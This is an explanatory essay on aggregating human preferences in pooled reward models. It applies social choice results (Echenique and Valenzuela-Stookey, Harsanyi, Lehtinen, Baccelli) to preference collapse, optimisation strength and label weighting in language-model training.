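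The researchers varied the weights openly, using simulated people with artificial preferences and a random tenth of them as a priority group. When human labels covered 20% of comparisons, doubling the priority group's weight raised its average utility by 9 to 10 percentage points and lowered the overall average. More than a third of the human labels went to the priority group. A separate setting, which gave more weight to whoever the labels represented worst, raised the average utility of the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 percentage points when used alone.

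These choices mattered much less after training. Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of weights on two collections of simulated people. Each measure of how well the trained model predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points across the combinations, while their method of choosing comparisons differed from simpler methods by at least 0.37 points.

Even so, weights may still matter a lot in a pooled reward model. Ding and colleagues gave the trained model a profile of each person, so it could learn that Ada prefers the religious reply and Ben the secular one. The model did not have to fit everyone's preferences with a single score, so people competed only for human labels.

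## Counting choices instead of adding utilities

A developer who cannot justify any common unit of utility might argue that pooling doesn't need one, because it counts how often raters choose each answer. On this view, counting choices no more compares people's satisfactions than counting ballots does. Two economists recently formalized this idea. It describes the win rates in the data well, but it describes the trained model only under special conditions.

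### Why choices do not reveal average utility

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups and two options, *a* and *b*. Everyone gets a utility of 0 from *b*. In the first group, 90% of people get 1 from *a* and 10% get −1. In the second, 30% get 1 and 70% get −1. The group averages for *a* are 0.8 and −0.4, so the overall average is 0.2, and *a* is the better option.

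Now suppose that people in the second group care three times as much, so that they get 3 or −3 from a. Their average falls to −1.2 and the overall average to −0.2, which makes b the better option. But everyone makes the same choices as before, so a planner could not tell the two cases apart from any amount of choice data. The planner could decide that everyone's utilities run from −1 to 1, but Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey think the planner could not then claim to maximise average utility in any meaningful sense.

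They propose combining people's choices instead of adding their utilities. Across both groups, 60% of people choose a, so in both cases a planner who gives everyone equal weight should choose a 60% of the time.

### A Pareto condition on choice probabilities

Harsanyi required the social ranking to respect unanimous preferences. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey require the planner to respect whatever is true of everyone's choice probabilities. If everybody picks x from a menu more often than y, the planner must too, and if everybody picks x at least twice as often as y, so must the planner. In general, we can assign any number to each option on a menu. If the average of these numbers over each person's choices is zero or more, the average over the planner's choices must be too.

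A planner who maximises average utility breaks this condition. In the original example, that planner always chooses a, even though both groups choose b at least 10% of the time.

The main theorem is that a planner meets the condition exactly when its choice probabilities are a weighted average of individuals' choice probabilities, with the same weights for every menu. Such an average meets the condition because an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative. For one menu of two options, the converse holds because the condition keeps the planner's probability of choosing a between the two groups' probabilities, 30% and 90%, and every number in that range is a weighted average of the two. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the same weights work for every menu. The theorem covers menus of lotteries. It assumes that individuals are almost never indifferent and that everyone,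 including the planner, maximises expected utility, with a utility function that can vary randomly between choices.

The planner in this theorem has to randomise, and acts as if it picked a person at random and followed that person's choice. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey see this as an advantage. When there is one dose of medicine for two people, the planner tosses a coin, as Diamond thought fairness required. When majority preferences form a cycle, each person gets their favourite some of the time.

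But drawing people by lot can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose Ada gets 1 from the religious reply and 0 from the secular one, Ben gets the reverse, and a compromise reply gives each of them 0.9. Neither would choose the compromise from the three replies, so under the condition the planner can't choose it either. The planner instead picks each person's favourite half the time, which gives each of them 0.5 on average. Both would prefer to have the compromise for certain, so a condition that respects unanimous choices can violate a unanimous preference about outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise find that drawing raters by lot produces low welfare when the best model is a compromise unlike anyone's ideal.

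### Median instead of average effects

Economists often measure a person's gain from a policy by compensating variation, the amount of money we could take from the person after the change and leave them as well off as before. A loss counts as a negative amount. Economists usually average these amounts, but Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey use their theorem to argue for reporting the median as well.

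Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's test case is an American trade policy. From 1981, the United States government persuaded Japan to limit its car exports, which raised prices. An earlier study had estimated the average loss at $317 per household among car buyers. When they reproduced the analysis, they found an average loss of $319 or $331, depending on which households they counted as likely buyers, but the median loss was zero to the nearest dollar. Most car buyers lost very little, although the average had suggested significant harm to buyers in general.

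The median does not fit Harsanyi's framework. Suppose one policy gives Ada £10 and costs Ben £1, and another does the reverse. With two people, the economists' definition takes the lower amount as the median, so the median effect of each policy is a £1 loss. Yet both people would welcome a coin toss between the policies, provided they don't mind a small risk. However, the median is consistent with the theorem about choices, because it is the payment at which a planner who weights everyone equally would choose the old and new situations equally often.

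For a choice between two answers, judging by the median amounts to a majority vote. In the earlier population where 60 raters gained 5 from answer A and 40 lost 20, the average effect was −5 but the median is +5. The median would stay the same if the 40 lost 2,000 each. Ignoring how much the losers lose protects the result from errors in measuring strength of preference and from the larger sums of money that rich people can offer. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey accept that this method counts making one person better off the same as making another better off, which they call "an interpersonal comparison of ordinal, but not cardinal, preferences".

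### From the win rate to the trained model

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey do not discuss AI training, so applying their theorem to pooled reward models is an inference rather than a published result.

The pooled win rate of answer A over answer B is an average of raters' choice probabilities, weighted by each rater's share of the labels. If each rater's share is the same for every pair of answers, the win rates meet the condition on choice probabilities. The data then match the choices of a planner who picks a rater at random, so nobody has to decide whose preference is stronger.

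Whether the trained model behaves like that planner depends on the last step of training. Write p for A's win rate, so that the score gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). With τ again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model's odds of giving A are

(starting odds) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ).

If the starting odds are even and τ is 1, the model gives A with probability p, as often as a randomly drawn rater would choose it. With other settings the two rates differ, as the table shows for a win rate of 59.6%.

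| τ | Score gap multiplied by | Model gives A, from an even start | Model gives A, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 59.6% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 68.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 87.5% | 43.7% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 98.0% | 84.4% |

Stronger optimisation has the same effect as changing people's weights. The 59.6% came from 60 raters who chose A 99.3% of the time and 40 who almost never did. To get 87.5% by drawing raters at random, we would have to draw from the 60 about 88% of the time instead of 60%. On a pair where the other group's favourite wins, the weights would shift towards that group, so no single set of weights describes the model any longer.

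If optimisation is strong enough, there may be no suitable weights even for one pair of options. In the two-group example, option a has a pooled win rate of 60%. With τ = 0.1, a model that initially chose both options equally often would end up choosing a 98.3% of the time, more often than either group does.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, identify the same two requirements for a match: a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, and a τ of 1. They call the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority's preferences, "preference collapse." Equal starting probabilities were rare when they generated pairs of answers with two small language models. The starting model usually made one answer far more probable than the other, perhaps because longer answers have lower probabilities.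 The reward model's preferences were much less lopsided.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a reward for varied answers, so that the language model ideally gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score. A practical version reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29% in one experiment and 41% in the other. A developer who defends pooling as a way of counting choices has good reason to use this method. But it matches the language model to the reward model's scores, which may not match the raters' choices.

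With more than two answers, the splits implied by the scores often differ from the splits in the labels. In the earlier circle of preferences, for example, the equal scores imply an even split on every pair, although two thirds of the labels for each pair favour one answer.

Scores can match people's choices between every pair of replies and still give the wrong probabilities when there are more than two replies. Suppose Ada always chooses the religious reply and Ben always chooses a secular one. There are two secular replies that differ only in wording, and Ben picks between them at random. Every pair splits evenly, so all three replies get the same score. If the starting model writes them equally often, the trained model gives a secular reply two thirds of the time. Picking Ada or Ben at random and following that person's choice would give a secular reply only half the time, so the second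 wording doubles Ben's weight relative to Ada's.

### Equal say as a fair procedure

People usually defend equal votes without claiming that everyone has equally strong preferences. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, notes that we can read "one person, one vote" purely as a principle of equal opportunity to influence the result. On this reading, it implies nothing about which result is best. A developer could likewise defend giving each person an equal share of the labels without making any claim about average welfare.

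Choosing by lottery whose preference decides each answer fits this defence. Nobody's preference is certain to lose, and because a chatbot answers many questions, each person's share of the decisions would come close to their chance of being drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under such a lottery, even if they don't know their chance of being drawn.

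Pooled labels give people an equal say only if everyone chooses equally consistently. In the earlier example, Ada chose her favourite 95.3% of the time and Ben chose his 62.2% of the time, so the religious reply had a win rate of 66.5% even though each supplied half the labels. To give them an equal say, the developer would have to work out which reply each of them prefers and count each preference once. Labelling also differs from voting because voters live with the result, whereas raters are often contractors who answer on behalf of millions of users.

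The more serious objection is that a majority with little at stake can override a minority with much at stake. Suppose 95 raters slightly prefer recipes without an allergy warning, and five raters with severe allergies need the warning. All 100 label equally often and always choose the answer they prefer. Picking a rater at random and giving the answer that rater prefers would include the warning 5% of the time. A model that starts out equally likely to include or omit the warning, and is trained with τ = 0.2, would include it about once in 2.5 million answers. This seems unfair to the five, even though every rater had the same number of labels.

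Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey report that their rule always achieves some minimum fraction of the best possible welfare, however strong people's preferences are, as long as every group has some weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a lottery over people can lose nearly all of the possible gain. The two results are compatible if they measure welfare from different zero points. Suppose we measure each person's utility from their worst option, then draw one of 100 people with equal chances and choose that person's favourite. Each person has at least a 1% chance of getting their favourite, so the expected total is at least 1% of the best possible total, though that guarantee would do little to protect the people with allergies. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare from what random answers would give, so one person's loss can cancel other people's gains and no minimum is guaranteed.

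In Wojtowicz and colleagues' data from 2,387 people on chatbot replies, neither giving people an equal say nor adding utilities protected everyone from harm. Pooled training, the lottery and a model that maximised total utility each left some people worse off than random answers would have.

Other methods that count choices face a similar difficulty. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that maximal lotteries can favour language models that do very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users.

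A defender of equal say could respond by giving more weight to people with more at stake, and Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey allow judgements about strength of preference to influence the weights. But the developer would then be comparing people's stakes, and counting choices was meant to avoid that comparison.

### Judging the method and judging the outcome

The economist Clifford Hildreth argued in 1953 that majority voting already involves comparing people, because it weighs the number who would gain against the number who would lose. Lehtinen replies that no voting method compares utilities. A method works on ballots, which often differ from people's true preferences because people vote strategically. People make comparisons when they evaluate the result, and they compare the voters' utilities whatever method produced it.

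Lehtinen illustrates the difference with an example of Arrow's. Two voters get 1 from option A and 0.9 from option B, a third gets 0.5 from A and 1 from B, and all three get 0 from option C. B has the higher total, 2.8 to 2.5. If C drops out and the voters again give their best option 1 and their worst 0, A wins 2 to 1. Lehtinen still considers B better, because nobody's feelings about A and B have changed. The voters just can no longer show how close the two options are for them.

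This supports a developer's claim that fitting a reward model is only arithmetic on labels, but not the further claim that the resulting answers are good for people on average, which is a judgement about utilities.

Lehtinen argues that such judgements are legitimate when we compare methods, even though nobody can observe the utilities. A researcher can assume a set of utilities, apply every method to it and see which methods select the option with the highest total. The assumption does not favour any method in advance, because all of them are tested on the same utilities. In his simulations, which used randomly generated utilities, the common voting methods he studied selected that option more often when people voted strategically. This result held when he changed how he compared voters' utilities.

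His argument justifies research that measures how much average utility different training methods lose. It is less useful to a developer with one particular dataset, who still cannot tell from the labels whether a rater has strong preferences or merely chooses consistently. Testing every method on the same assumed utilities compares the methods fairly, but it does not show which assumption is true of these raters.

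### Comparing something other than welfare

Many early social choice theorists took Arrow's theorem to show that a group cannot make satisfactory decisions without comparing its members' welfare. Most later theorists reject this, because the Borda count and relative utilitarianism avoid dictatorship without assuming that welfare is comparable. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022), the philosopher Jean Baccelli agrees that the original claim was wrong but argues that a broader version is right.

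The Borda count compares how many options each person ranks below a given one. If Ada ranks four replies below the religious one and Ben ranks only one below it, we can compare those counts whatever units we use for their utilities. Relative utilitarianism compares how far up each person's own utility range an option lies. Both methods drop Arrow's independence condition, and Baccelli argues that this helps because the other options then provide information that can be compared between people. He concludes that any method that respects unanimity and has no dictator must compare either people's welfare or some other information about them.

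A pooled reward model that can score each answer freely ranks answers by their Borda scores, so it compares how often different people choose each answer. Ada's 95% is larger than Ben's 62% whatever their utilities are. The developer can therefore truthfully say that pooling doesn't require comparing people's welfare, but it still involves a comparison between people.

Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond have suggested that a claim this broad may not be very profound, since even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. Baccelli answers that the claim has content once we exclude dictators, because it identifies what the escapes from Arrow's theorem have in common. For a developer, it also shows the need to justify giving equal choice frequencies equal influence when one person is choosing between styles and another between safe and unsafe advice. Baccelli does not say whether ranks or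 frequencies are a good ethical basis for decisions, which he treats as a separate question for each method.

### Weights on people

Ignoring strength of preference does not settle how much each person counts. The theorem about choice probabilities allows any set of weights, as Harsanyi's theorem does. A planner could satisfy its conditions by giving Ada a weight of 99% and Ben 1%.

The weights do become easier to interpret. In Harsanyi's theorem, we can't interpret a weight without knowing the unit of the person's utility. In Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's approach, we can set the weights by asking how many people of one type must become better off to count the same as one person of another type. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users are religious and the rest are secular, but religious raters supply only 10% of the labels. Each secular user then has a weight of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and each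 religious user a weight of 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, so making one secular user better off counts the same as making almost four religious users better off.

A developer can correct this by reweighting the labels, but must first decide whom the weights should represent, such as current users, everyone the answers affect, or a country's population. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in standard training, the makeup of the labelling pool already sets the weights. They leave open who should have the authority to choose the weights.
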